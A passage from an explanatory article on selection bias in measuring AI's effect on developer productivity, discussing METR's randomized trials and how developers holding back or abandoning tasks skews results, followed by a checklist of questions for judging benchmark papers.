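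The design didn't remove every selection pressure. The researchers asked for issues of at most two hours, and one developer described them as "sampled from the small end" of the usual work. The study left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Developers chose the order of their work after they knew the assignments, so they could have saved some issues for when they had more energy. People who rely heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. A few developers left assigned issues unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, but those who finished everything showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

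One result suggests that the choice of issues matters a great deal. Developers were not slowed down on issues where they had predicted that AI would save at least a third of the time. The subgroups are small, but developers seem to have been too optimistic overall while still having some idea of where AI would help most. If they had kept the issues with high predicted savings out of the trial, AI would have looked worse.

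This happened in the next trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

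In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the four, AI saves only about 7% on the remaining seven. The coin toss can't correct this, because it only divides the tasks that the developer submitted.

Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. This is a more serious problem because it happened after the coin toss and so affects the comparison. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

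METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger and calls its data only very weak evidence of their size.

METR is considering several changes, including shorter trials with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but somebody at METR would have to choose them. A compromise would be to draw issues at random from each project's public list and pay developers to do them. Developers could still refuse some, but METR would know which ones and could compare them with the rest.

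### Questions for a reader who has only the paper

Readers usually can't rerun a benchmark, but they can look for signs of selection bias in the published paper. If the paper leaves out information they need to check for bias, that is a reason to apply the score only to the tasks in the benchmark, though it isn't evidence of bias.

1. What work is the claim about, and which parts of it could never have entered the benchmark?
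2. Did the team choose the tasks by a fixed rule, at random or by judgement?
3. Had anyone seen a model's results before the final choice? If so, is that model, or a close relative, in the ranking?
4. Who chose the tasks, who wrote them and who graded the answers, and does any of them sell a product in the comparison?
5. How many candidates did the team reject, and for what reasons?
6. How many projects and authors supplied the tasks, and how large is the biggest share?
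7. Does the margin of error allow for other tasks and other authors, or only for running the same tasks again?
8. Did anyone test a model on the excluded tasks? If not, how much smaller would the leader's advantage have to be on them for the ranking to change?
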